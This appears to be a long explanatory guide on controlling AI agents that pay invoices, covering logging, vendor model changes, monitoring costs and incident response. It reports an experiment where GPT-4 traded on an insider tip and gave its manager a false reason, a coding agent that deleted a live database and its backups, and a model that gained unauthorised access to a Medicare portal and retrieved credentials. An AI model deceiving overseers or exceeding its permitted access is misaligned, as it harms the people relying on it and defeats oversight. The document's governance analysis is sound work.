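An agent's explanation of its action can be false. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason. GPT-4 is an old model and the researchers designed the situation to encourage this behavior, so newer agents may do this much less often. Explanations can also be wrong without any concealment. In a study of financial classification tasks, models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match what had driven their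 answers.

An agent can also reach the same decision from different evidence each time. Khatchadourian had two 2026 models run invented banking-compliance and data-quality tasks three times each. Their decisions agreed about 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, with inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. Some of the differences were trivial changes of wording, but others changed what the agent saw. In one case, the agent reached the same decision on all three runs, even though its search returned nothing on the first run and a summary of 50 earlier cases on the other two, because it had worded the search differently.

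In the invented company, an agent might write "delivery confirmed" in its explanation when its log contains no call to the delivery records. A reviewer can still use the explanation to decide what to check, but it counts as evidence only when the log, the order or the warehouse record supports it.

### What vendor reports leave uncovered

The most useful assurance report from a vendor is one in which the vendor's auditor has tested the controls over a stated period. According to the PCAOB, a report that only describes the controls gives no evidence that they worked.

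The report may not cover the company's whole financial year. If it covers the 12 months to September and the financial year ends in December, it won't cover a model change made in November. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor should then ask management what has changed since September and may need further evidence.

The report may also leave out the AI model or another firm that supplies it. Its conclusions may depend on customers operating certain controls, such as removing the logins of staff who leave. The auditor should check that the company operates these controls.

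Even a report with no gaps can't show that the agent reads this company's invoices correctly. Uniqus Consultech calls vendor evidence, including benchmark scores, "input, not proof". A single published score may come from a lucky run, since an unchanged agent's results can vary as much as they did for Galeone and colleagues.

The company can close much of the gap without access to the vendor's systems. *AS 2201* allows an auditor to test the customer's own controls over a vendor's work, such as redoing selected items or comparing the vendor's output with source documents. The invented company's random sample of 598 invoices and its daily matching are both controls of this kind, so they are more useful to the auditor than another certificate.

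### How fast companies can investigate, and what logging costs

Many organisations apparently couldn't quickly reconstruct what an agent did. Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026) reports a May survey of 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers. In it, 13% said they could investigate a questioned AI-driven action in real time, 18% said they could finish within hours, and 22% said they couldn't investigate reliably at all. Pathlock's announcement doesn't describe the other 47%, who presumably fall somewhere between. It also reports that 48% couldn't trace an agent's activity from start to finish across their systems.

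Pathlock sells software for access and financial controls, so it benefits from a worrying survey result. Respondents also estimated their performance and were not timed. A real exercise might produce worse figures, because people tend to discover missing logs only when they need them. A Cloud Security Alliance survey also found that detecting and responding to agent incidents often takes hours or days. The Alliance says that survey had 445 responses and that Zenity, another vendor, paid for it.

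The invented company probably doesn't need to investigate in real time. If it holds payments for a daily bank run, an answer within a few hours would still stop the payments, but by the next day another day's payments would have left.

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping good records. If each record takes 5 megabytes, including the PDF, 12,000 invoices a month produce about 5 terabytes over seven years. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about $100 a month by the end of that period. The staff time needed to connect records from several systems costs much more. The logs also hold suppliers' bank details and employees' names, so they need their own access limits.

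A single error can justify that work. Suppose the company learns that a prompt used for four days caused the agent to misread some suppliers' discounts. If each record includes the prompt version and the supplier, staff might narrow the problem to 300 payments and recheck them in 20 hours. Without those fields, they might have to recheck the whole month's unreviewed payments, which would cost $29,400, the same as reviewing them all beforehand.

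Emett and colleagues describe the aim as "traceability, not paperwork" and would match the amount of documentation to the risk. The invoice agent should have a full record for every payment, because nobody knows in advance which one an auditor will question. For the policy-search assistant, the question, the answer and the page it came from are probably enough. If the company has to save space, it could first discard the agent's reasoning text on routine payments, which is long and proves little. It should keep the tool calls, which are much shorter and show what the agent looked at.

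## Deciding when controls must be updated

Test results apply only to the version tested, so the hypothetical company has to know when its invoice agent has changed enough to make them unreliable, and how much work the change requires. If the company waited for an annual review, a fault could continue for months, but the staff don't have time for a full review after every small edit.

### Framework, control or configuration

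The control framework contains the general rules, such as who may raise an agent's payment limit and which changes need a test. The invented company might revise the framework once a year, and also before first letting an agent act without approval. A control is a single check, such as the 45-day rule for duplicate invoices. The company revises a control when it no longer covers the risk, for example because a supplier has started billing through two subsidiaries. The agent's configuration is its model, prompt, thresholds, tools and data sources, and staff may change part of it every week.

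A company can be up to date in one of these and behind in the others. Avalara asked about the framework, so the 30% who had not updated theirs may have changed their agents' configurations many times, with or without testing the changes.

After a configuration change, a company usually needs new evidence that its existing controls work, but it doesn't need to change the controls. Uniqus Consultech makes an exception when the model's behaviour is integral to how a key control prevents or detects errors in the accounts, and treats the versions before and after the change as separate controls. A new model is therefore a new control if the company relies on the agent to match invoices, but not if a fixed-rule program does the matching, even though the new model may read invoices better or worse.

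### Five routes by which an agent changes

Uniqus Consultech identifies five routes by which an agent's behaviour can change. The table adapts its advice to the invoice agent.

| Route | Example | How the company detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own edits | The IT manager rewords the prompt | The system records every edit and alerts the control owner | Test and approve the edit before it goes live |
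| New model versions | The vendor retires the current model | Vendor notices and a list of retirement dates | Test the replacement, reset the thresholds and check that staff can restore the old version |
| Feedback and memory | The agent stores a clerk's correction and reuses it | A monthly list of everything added to its memory | Remove bad entries, retest at set intervals and keep limits and thresholds out of reach of feedback |
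| Silent vendor changes | The model's name stays the same but its behaviour changes | The same test invoices, run again every week | Investigate, and send more invoices to people meanwhile |
| Upstream data | Someone renames a field in the ordering system | Counts and totals compared at both ends of each transfer, with alerts for missing fields | Hold the affected invoices and retest if the change could alter a decision |

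A company may not foresee the effects of its own edits to an agent. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make the agent less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent write worse code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

A new model can be better overall and still break a process built around the old one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude models. One wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A person could work around such differences, but accounting software that expects an invoice amount in a fixed format might reject or misread it.

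A model may upgrade automatically, depending on the customer's settings. Microsoft, which hosts models for other companies, lets a company move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. If the company opts out and does not upgrade manually, its agent stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so a company using one can get a new model without editing anything. The agent register should record which arrangement applies to each agent.

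Feedback can change how an agent behaves even if its model doesn't learn during use. Suppose a clerk moves one contractor's invoice from repairs to equipment, and the agent stores the correction as an example. It may then charge all of that contractor's later work to equipment, including real repairs. Corrections can also become obsolete. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, found that rules are easy to add after an error, but nothing signals when a better model makes them unnecessary. It recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and when to retest it. This is one developer's experience, but the record takes only a minute to make.

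Changes in upstream data can do harm even when the model and prompt stay the same. Emett and colleagues describe a logistics team whose AI system combined data from several carriers. One carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The team added a nightly check that compares expected fields with those received. In another example, a supplier's new contract template used unfamiliar wording, which the system read as "no discount".

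### How often vendors change models silently

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers make models available. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its reply and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

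Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many firms host. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The risk of a silent change therefore seems to depend heavily on who hosts the model. The researchers counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones. They also couldn't confirm what had happened, because two of the four providers they asked did not reply and the other two said they could not share details.

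A later test found changes more often. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The endpoints were inexpensive on average, so a company that buys directly from a leading vendor may see fewer changes.

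Both methods are cheap enough to run every hour, at roughly 14 and 52 cents per endpoint per year. They detect that something has changed, but not whether the agent now misreads invoices. The first method needs probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway returned. The second needs a setting that minimises randomness, and Anthropic removed that setting from its October 2026 interface. A company using the newest Claude models has to rerun test invoices instead.

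An AI product can change without notice even when the customer keeps the model at one version. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three overlapping product changes caused the complaints, and the underlying models had not changed. One of the changes lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. A customer who recorded only the model version would have missed all three. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

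A fault may also affect only some requests. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A routine adjustment later that month raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. At the invented company, 0.8% would be about 88 unreviewed payments a month, which a small sample could miss.

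### How quickly models retire

The hypothetical company could keep its agent on one model version for a little over a year. The table lists dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's similar schedule.

| Model | Version dated | Retirement date | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
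| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |

Google's model lifetimes are similar or shorter. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed an image model that would retire exactly one year after release, and others released in August 2025 that would last less than 11 months.

An annual review could keep pace with one forced change every 14 to 17 months if companies got enough notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. If a 60-day notice begins at a random point in the year, the chance that an annual review takes place before the model is retired is about one in six (60/365). For a quarterly review, the chance is about two-thirds. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, but only three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews. A company can therefore gain months to prepare by choosing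 a vendor and model with a longer notice period.

A company that adopts every new release has far more changes to assess. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates fall a year after release. Based on those dates, it released five versions of its Opus model in 2026, in February, April, May, July and September. By the autumn, an assessment from January would have described a model five releases behind the current one.

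Vendors can also retire the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing tool and its stored prompts to close on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks before GPT-5's scheduled retirement. A company that used all three had to move its tests and prompts while replacing the model. Microsoft advises customers to give each AI application a named model owner, keep a list of retirement dates and have a tested fallback.

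### Calendar reviews, trigger events and continuous monitoring

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anything seems wrong. It suits problems that build up gradually, such as a threshold that staff have raised in five small steps. It is also the best time to remove rules that no longer serve a purpose. After the misread contract template, the team in Emett and colleagues' example began reviewing every active supplier's template each quarter. But a fault that starts the day after a review can last until the next one.

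A trigger event starts a review outside the regular schedule. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt template or method of ranking retrieved documents changes, or after a major update to the documents. If the company knows about the change in advance, it can test before any harm occurs. But a trigger works only if someone reports the event, so it will miss vendor changes that aren't announced and prompt edits that employees make outside the approved system.

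Continuous monitoring measures results as they arrive, such as errors in sampled payments, the number of exceptions and the total paid. It can reveal a change even when nobody knows the cause, but only if the change affects something the company measures. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that monitoring only error messages and response times will miss a decline in quality, since a wrong payment may go through quickly and without an error message. A very slow decline can also go unnoticed if the company compares each month's results only with the previous month's. Emett and colleagues therefore also want periodic evaluations, using past and hypothetical cases, independent challenge or simulated attacks.

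The methods work best together because each supports the others. Monitoring detects unannounced changes, which then become trigger events. The calendar review checks whether the triggers and alarms still suit the agent, which may have taken on new tasks since they were set.

### What a late discovery costs

The exposure window is the time between a change that weakens a control and its detection. The extra amount wrongly paid during that time is:

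extra wrong payments = N × V × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here, N is the number of unreviewed payments a month, V is their average value, p₀ and p₁ are the error rates before and after the change, and D is the delay in months. Suppose a silent change raises the invoice agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%. Each month of delay then costs:

11,040 × $2,500 × 1.5% = $414,000

If the change is equally likely to happen at any time between two checks, the average delay is half the interval. Annual checks therefore have an average delay of 6 months and allow about $2.5 million of extra wrong payments, compared with 1.5 months and $620,000 for quarterly checks, and 0.5 months and $207,000 for monthly checks. In the worst case, the change comes just after a check and these figures double.

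Those figures assume that the first check after the change always finds it. Suppose instead that each check consists of 25 randomly chosen payments. At a 2% error rate, the chance that all 25 are correct is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The fault then continues until at least the next check. If m is the chance that a check misses the fault and T is the interval between checks, the average delay becomes:

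D = T/2 + T × m/(1 − m)

With m at 60%, the average delay is about twice the interval, or four times as long as before.

| Interval between checks | Cost if every check works | Average delay with 25 payments sampled | Cost with 25 payments sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $2.5 million | 24 months | $10 million |
| 3 months | $620,000 | 6 months | $2.5 million |
| 1 month | $207,000 | 2 months | $840,000 |

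A quarterly check of 25 payments therefore performs no better than an annual check that always works. The $10 million figure is unrealistic because a supplier, an auditor or the bank reconciliation would probably expose the fault within two years. The calculation also assumes that the fixed rules miss the extra errors. If matching and duplicate checks stopped 35 of every 55, as in the earlier example, the monthly cost would fall to about $151,000.

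Checking more payments helps, but the company also has to avoid false alarms. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 25 contains at least one error about 12% of the time, so one error is weak evidence of a change. If the company checked 300 payments a month and investigated when four or more were wrong, it would detect the rise to 2% about 85% of the time. It would have a false alarm in about 6.5% of normal months, or roughly one in 15. The checks would take a clerk 20 hours a month and reduce the expected cost of the silent change from $840,000 to about $280,000. Both cost estimates assume that the clerk recognises every error in the sample.

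A weekly run of test invoices could shorten the window further. If it always detected the change, the average delay would be half a week and the cost about $48,000. Staff would also have fewer payments to recheck. They might have to recheck 2,760 after a weekly run finds a problem, which takes 184 hours. A quarterly check might leave them with 33,120, more than a year's work for one clerk. Uniqus Consultech cautions that such a test narrows the window but does not prove the exact date or cause of the change.

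### Judging whether the agent has changed

*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions of an agent by running both on the same cases and calculating the share with a different outcome, such as paying an invoice instead of sending it to a person. If 18 of the 598 test invoices have a different outcome, the share is 3%. Someone has to inspect those 18 because some may be improvements. The share also excludes invoices that both versions pay but the new version pays in the wrong amount, so the company should compare amounts and account codes too.

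Some of the 18 may also be normal variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Those are old models, and an invoice agent may be steadier, but the company should run its unchanged agent twice to measure how much its results normally vary. Without that figure, it can't interpret the 3%. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change, but a single failure could also be normal variation.

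*RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as the permanent set. The permanent set lets the company compare versions, while fresh invoices reveal problems with layouts and suppliers that have appeared since it built the set.

Even a good test will let some faulty versions through. In an experiment described in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a screening process for upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, caught 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and rejected none of the 18 sound ones. A company should therefore watch an upgraded agent as closely as a newly launched one and keep the previous version ready to restore.

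### A schedule for the invoice agent

The company can decide in advance how much work each kind of event requires. The lightest response is a note in the agent register. Requalification repeats some or all of the acceptance tests. The company must redesign a control when the agent can do something that the existing checks do not cover. Suspension stops the agent while people pay suppliers by the manual procedure.

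Neither COSO nor Uniqus Consultech sets deadlines, so the ones in this example are judgments. A company with slower or smaller payments could allow more time.

| Event | Response | Who decides | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a model that the company has not adopted | Note | IT manager | Within five working days |
| Someone proposes a change to the prompt or a threshold | Short retest of the affected cases and a random selection of others | Chief financial officer | Before the change goes live |
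| The company adopts a new model or new text-recognition software | Full retest | Head of accounts payable | Before it goes live, and 30 days before the old version retires |
| The weekly test differs from its normal range | Investigation and retest, with more invoices sent to people | Head of accounts payable | Start the same day; finish within five working days |
| An important data field changes or disappears | Hold affected invoices, then retest | Head of accounts payable | Before payment resumes |
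| The agent is to gain a tool, a higher limit or a new type of payment | Redesigned control and full retest | Chief financial officer, after a challenge from the risk team | Before the agent gains it |
| The agent tries to change bank details, or a payment gets past the gate's limits | Suspension | IT manager or head of accounts payable, without waiting for approval | Immediately |
| No event | Review of memory, thresholds and triggers; yearly review of the framework | Control owner; chief financial officer for the framework | Quarterly and yearly |

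Either manager can suspend the agent alone because a mistaken suspension causes some late payments, while a delay in suspending it could cost more than $20,000 a working day in the earlier example. Restarting the agent should require the chief financial officer's approval.

Alarm thresholds should also reflect how much a delay could cost. In one of Emett and colleagues' examples, a forecasting model is retrained or rolled back to an earlier version after its results miss the tolerance for two consecutive periods. This rule avoids reacting to one odd month and may suit a forecast that people review. For the invoice agent, however, waiting for a second bad month could cost another $414,000.

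After a retest, someone has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. Emett and colleagues describe an expense-monitoring model that returns to use only after people have compared it with the previous version and both the control owner and the reviewers have approved it. The invented company could use the same rule for its invoice agent, since the clerks who handle the agent's exceptions may notice problems that the head of accounts payable would miss.

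### Whether frequent updates do more harm than good

A control that changes often may not run long enough for anyone to show that it works. According to Uniqus Consultech, a replacement control has to operate for a sufficient period, and the external auditor may still test the old one if it mattered to the audit. A company that replaces a control during the year may therefore need evidence for both versions.

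This problem is more serious when the control operates less often. If the invoice agent gets a new model on 1 December, it will make about 11,040 unreviewed payments by the end of the year, enough for a large sample. An agent that drafts month-end accruals would go through only one month-end, so a late change could leave management with too little evidence, even if the new model is better.

Staff time is limited too. If 30 events occurred in a year and the company responded to each with a full 40-hour retest, the testing would take 1,200 hours, or seven and a half months of one clerk's time. People doing that much repetitive testing would probably become less careful, as reviewers do after many approvals.

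Grading events by risk removes most of this work. If 20 of the 30 events need only a half-hour note, eight need a six-hour retest and two need a full retest, the total falls to 138 hours. But a busy team may call a significant change minor, so the company should write down the grades beforehand and have someone other than the person proposing the change choose the grade.

Grouping changes can also save time, but its supporters may overlook that if staff only test the changes together and see worse results, they can't tell which change caused them. *AI Assurance* considers changing the model and prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each separately before testing them together. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its instruction to be less wordy did harm when combined with other prompt changes. The invented company can group the approval, staff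 training and release date, but it should test each change separately first.

Freezing versions around the close protects the accounts and the people preparing them. For example, the company might allow no optional changes from 1 December until it has finished its annual accounts. It still needs an exception for urgent faults, because leaving a known error in place could do more harm than fixing it. The weekly test also has to continue, because a freeze doesn't prevent changes the vendor makes without notice.

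Vendors' retirement dates can conflict with a freeze. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. A company with a calendar financial year could switch in December, which leaves little operating history before year-end, or in January, while its staff are closing the books. January is probably better for the invoice agent. The company could run the replacement alongside the old version in December without letting it pay anyone, then switch in mid-January with a few days to spare. It might also gain time by using Opus 4.5 through another host, since Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for some Claude models.

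These measures reduce the work of frequent updates, but a small company may still be unable to retest its agent as fast as the agent changes. In that case, it is safer to lower the agent's payment limits, or return it to recommending payments, until the staff can keep up. Reviewing the agent less often would save work, but the vendor would keep changing it at the same pace.

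## Responding when an agent acts wrongly or a control fails

Even a company that retests its agent after every change will miss some faults, so it also needs a plan for stopping the agent and repairing the damage. In Avalara's survey, 46% of finance leaders said their response plan was untested or still in development. An untested plan can fail because of a small detail, such as a manager who has the authority to suspend the agent but lacks the login to do it.

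Avalara recommends a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident and agree on who will be told, who will make decisions, and how to pause the agent or restore an earlier version. The invented company should also occasionally repeat the switch-off drill from its acceptance tests, because a discussion won't show whether the switch works.

### The order of the response

The company could respond in seven steps:

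1. Suspend the agent and hold any payments that the bank has not yet sent.
2. Disable the agent's login and replace any passwords or keys it could have read.
3. Find every record the fault could have affected.
4. Reverse the wrong actions, or compensate for those nobody can reverse.
5. Pay urgent suppliers by the manual procedure.
6. Tell everyone who has to act or has a right to know.
7. Find the cause and correct it before restarting the agent.

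When a company suspends an agent, it also has to disable the agent's login. Otherwise the login may keep working, and a second copy of the agent, a scheduled task or a thief could use it. Staff should then save the logs and settings before changing anything else, because further changes may destroy the evidence they need in the last step.

The search for affected records should start from the last time the agent was known to work properly, rather than from the first reported error, since there may have been earlier ones.

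The steps overlap in practice. If money has gone to a criminal, someone has to phone the bank at once, because a recall is much less likely to succeed after the recipient has moved the money.

The manual procedure also has to be manageable for the available staff. If a clerk takes ten minutes to process an invoice by hand, the 552 invoices that the agent normally pays each day would take 92 hours. That would require more than 11 clerks, which the company doesn't have. Most suppliers expect payment within 30 days and can wait a little, so clerks might pay only the most urgent tenth, which would take about nine hours of work a day.

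A company can suspend only its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that failures can emerge between different organisations' agents in places no single organisation's controls can reach. If a supplier's agent keeps sending faulty invoices, the example company can block them, but it needs a named contact at the supplier to get the fault fixed.

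### Actions that nobody can undo

The fourth step depends on choices the company made when it designed the agent. A correcting entry is enough to fix a wrong ledger entry, but disclosing confidential data to an outsider can't be undone. If the company can't reverse an action, it has to design the agent so that the action requires an approval, is delayed or is blocked.

| Wrong action | Can the company reverse it? | What the original design needs |
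|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Yes, easily until it publishes the accounts | A match before posting |
| Payment waiting for the bank run | Yes | One bank run a day instead of instant payments |
| Overpayment to a genuine supplier | Usually, through a refund or credit | Matching, and limits for each supplier |
| Payment to a criminal's account | Often not | A person who verifies new bank details, and a holding period |
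| Deletion of records | Only from a backup | Backups the agent can't reach, and a delay before permanent deletion |
| Confidential data sent outside | No | No access to the data, or a person's approval before sending |

The company may be able to recover some of the cost from the agent's vendor. Avalara's respondents reported that 38% of contracts made the vendor fully liable for an agent's errors, 42% shared the liability, and 17% gave the vendor minimal accountability. Even a fully liable vendor only pays for the damage, and the company would probably have to prove that the agent caused it.

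### A deleted database

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost the live database its customers depended on in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the database and its backups in a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

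Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the agent had used an access key stored on disk. The first missing control was least privilege, since a coding agent rarely needs the power to delete live data. The second was a separate backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* blames much of the damage on Railway's system, which wiped the backups along with the database.

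A third control existed but did not cover the agent. Railway already delayed permanent deletion by 48 hours when a person deleted something through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. It has since applied the delay to both kinds of deletion and has been working on narrower access keys. The invented company could have the same gap if its accounting system holds large payments that a clerk enters on screen but not those that arrive through a direct connection.

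Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, although Railway had first indicated that it could not recover it. Crane and Railway each had an interest in how readers assigned blame, but their accounts agree on the main facts.

### A breach of a Medicare data portal

In the second case, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figure, and on 19 June 2026 it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service run by the agency Services Australia.

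The model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to the company statement quoted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

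OpenAI had intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics, but it had no technical control restricting this model to them. A payment limit written in a prompt has the same weakness. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Services Australia's server also had a vulnerability, whereas the access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare held when OpenAI's agents tried to bypass them.

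Detection and notification were slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It found the breach only because a July incident at another AI company, Hugging Face, had prompted it to review old training and test runs.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and sent the message to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Two other agencies whose sites OpenAI's models had accessed did not hear until 18 and 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

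The first email was also wrong about credentials. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the later public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A recipient who relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use. An early notice should separate what the company has ruled out from what it hasn't yet checked, and recipients should replace any credentials that might be affected without waiting for confirmation.

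Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). As described, the reporting duty would apply to AI companies, not to a manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices. The manufacturer still needs a list of contacts at its bank, main suppliers, auditor and any regulator it answers to, and someone to check that list at least once a year.

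### How common incidents are

Neither case involved a finance agent, and surveys give only a rough idea of how often such agents go wrong.

| Survey | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | An unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct | An average of 54 per organisation in a year |
| Enterprise Management Associates and Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% had seen it |
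| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% had at least one |

The IBM figure comes from a survey of 2,000 technology executives, described in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026). The survey's definition of an incident is very broad. In January, the invented company's clerk rejected 48 of the agent's recommendations, and each rejection corrected an unintended result. By IBM's definition, the company could have reported 48 incidents that month even though its review control was working as planned. An average can also hide large differences between companies, since a few with thousands of agents could raise it a lot.

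IBM's respondents rated 17% of the incidents as high severity, or about nine per organisation a year. These took more than four hours to contain. Containment time is a questionable measure of harm, though, because a criminal can receive a large payment in seconds, while a harmless formatting fault may take all day to fix.

The same definition may make automated controls look more effective than they are. IBM found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that had built controls into their AI systems, even though they ran 16 times as many agents as organisations relying on manual governance. Some of that difference is probably real, but an error that software corrects on its own doesn't need a person to correct it, so it isn't counted as an incident.

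The two 65% figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. In the survey reported by Lagonsin, more than half of the 65% had stopped the action before it did any damage. An agent that pays a duplicate invoice within its limits would not count in that survey, because it stayed within its scope, but it could count as an incident in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. Common effects of incidents in the Alliance's survey included data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%). Security vendors paid for or helped produce both surveys.

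Lagonsin's figures on response are more useful for planning. Only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. If the invented company paid invoices instantly throughout an eight-hour day, another 276 payments worth $690,000 would go out during a four-hour delay. If it sent payments to the bank once a day, the same delay might cost nothing.

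### Grading a control deficiency

After an incident, management has to judge how serious the underlying control deficiency is. The most serious grade is a material weakness. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough that the people who oversee financial reporting, usually the audit committee, should know about it.

A company can have a serious deficiency without losing any money, because the grade depends on what could have gone wrong. Suppose the invoice agent could edit suppliers' bank details for six months but never did. The company paid out about $166 million in that time using details the agent could have changed, and it may have avoided a loss by luck. If instead the agent tried to change the details and its login blocked the attempt, the access control worked. Management would then look for a deficiency in whatever let the hidden instruction reach the agent.

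Uniqus Consultech advises management to consider the failed control's purpose, the accounts it protects, how many transactions were exposed and for how long, the risk of fraud, and any related failures. Management should also consider compensating controls, meaning other controls that limit the same damage.

When another control catches an error, management has to consider whether it would catch such errors reliably. A daily duplicate check that stops a second payment is good evidence, but a supplier phoning to return the money isn't, because the supplier isn't one of the company's controls. The other control must also be precise enough, so a monthly review that questions only differences above $10 million can't compensate for a fault that might cause a $5 million error.

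If several agents share a faulty model, data source or other component, Uniqus Consultech would evaluate their exceptions together. For example, a shared fault could cause each of five agents to misstate the accounts by $1.5 million. Each agent's owner might consider that minor, but the total error could reach $7.5 million if all the misstatements were in the same direction. The dependencies listed in the agent register show which exceptions to group.

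### A fault in the invoice agent

Suppose the invented company's text-recognition vendor releases an update without notice, and the new version reads only the first page of each invoice. Some suppliers list deductions for returned goods on the second page, so the agent starts paying those suppliers' invoices in full. The fixed-rule matching program lets these payments through because the total on the first page agrees with the order and the delivery record.

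The weekly test on Monday produces wrong amounts for four invoices. The head of accounts payable suspends the agent before that day's bank run, and the IT manager saves the logs and disables the agent's login. From Wednesday to Friday, the agent paid 1,656 invoices without review. The stored PDFs show that 140 of them had more than one page, so a clerk can check all 140 in just over nine hours.

The clerk finds 31 overpayments averaging $600, or $18,600 in total. Suppliers agree to credit $15,000 against later invoices, and the company pursues the other $3,600. The clerk must also recheck any multi-page invoices among the 144 exceptions people approved in those three days, unless the approvers had read the whole PDF.

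The actual loss is tiny, so management estimates how large it could have become. At the same rate, the fault would cause overpayments of about $124,000 a month, or $1.5 million over a year. The yearly figure is well below the $5 million that would matter to this company's investors, and the weekly test would normally catch the fault much sooner. On its own, the deficiency probably isn't a material weakness.

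But the agent that drafts accounting entries uses the same software to read contracts. A missing page could contain the price of a large project, and without it a single accrual could be wrong by $5 million. If the accountant who approves the entries reads each contract in full, that review may be precise enough to serve as a compensating control. If the accountant reads only the agent's summary, management may have a material weakness even though every accrual so far has been correct.

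The vendor caused the fault, but the company's own deficiency is that an untested update could reach live invoices. The company can correct this in several places:

- **Register:** both agents' rows now show the shared software, its version and the incident.
- **Fixed rules:** a new check compares the number of pages in each PDF with the number the software read, and holds the invoice if they differ.
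- **Tests:** the library gains more multi-page invoices and contracts.
- **Contract:** the company asks the vendor for notice of updates, or for the option to stay on one version.

The agent then needs a full retest and the chief financial officer's approval before it restarts. To report the deficiency as corrected at year-end, the company also has to run the new check long enough beforehand for someone to test it.

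Restarting the agent creates a smaller problem, which is the backlog. If the agent was off for two days and clerks paid the urgent tenth of invoices by hand, about $2.5 million of invoices are waiting. The payment gate's daily limit of $1.8 million leaves room for only $420,000 a day beyond the usual payments, so clearing the backlog takes about six working days. Staff will want to raise the limit just when the company knows least about how well the repaired agent works. It's safer to let the backlog clear slowly and have people pay the invoices that are about to fall due.

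### Retiring an agent

A company may decide to replace the agent instead of repairing it. COSO's six-step cycle has no separate step for this, but Uniqus Consultech adds one because companies now replace models and tools so often. It warns that a retired agent's access may keep working and that its records may be lost.

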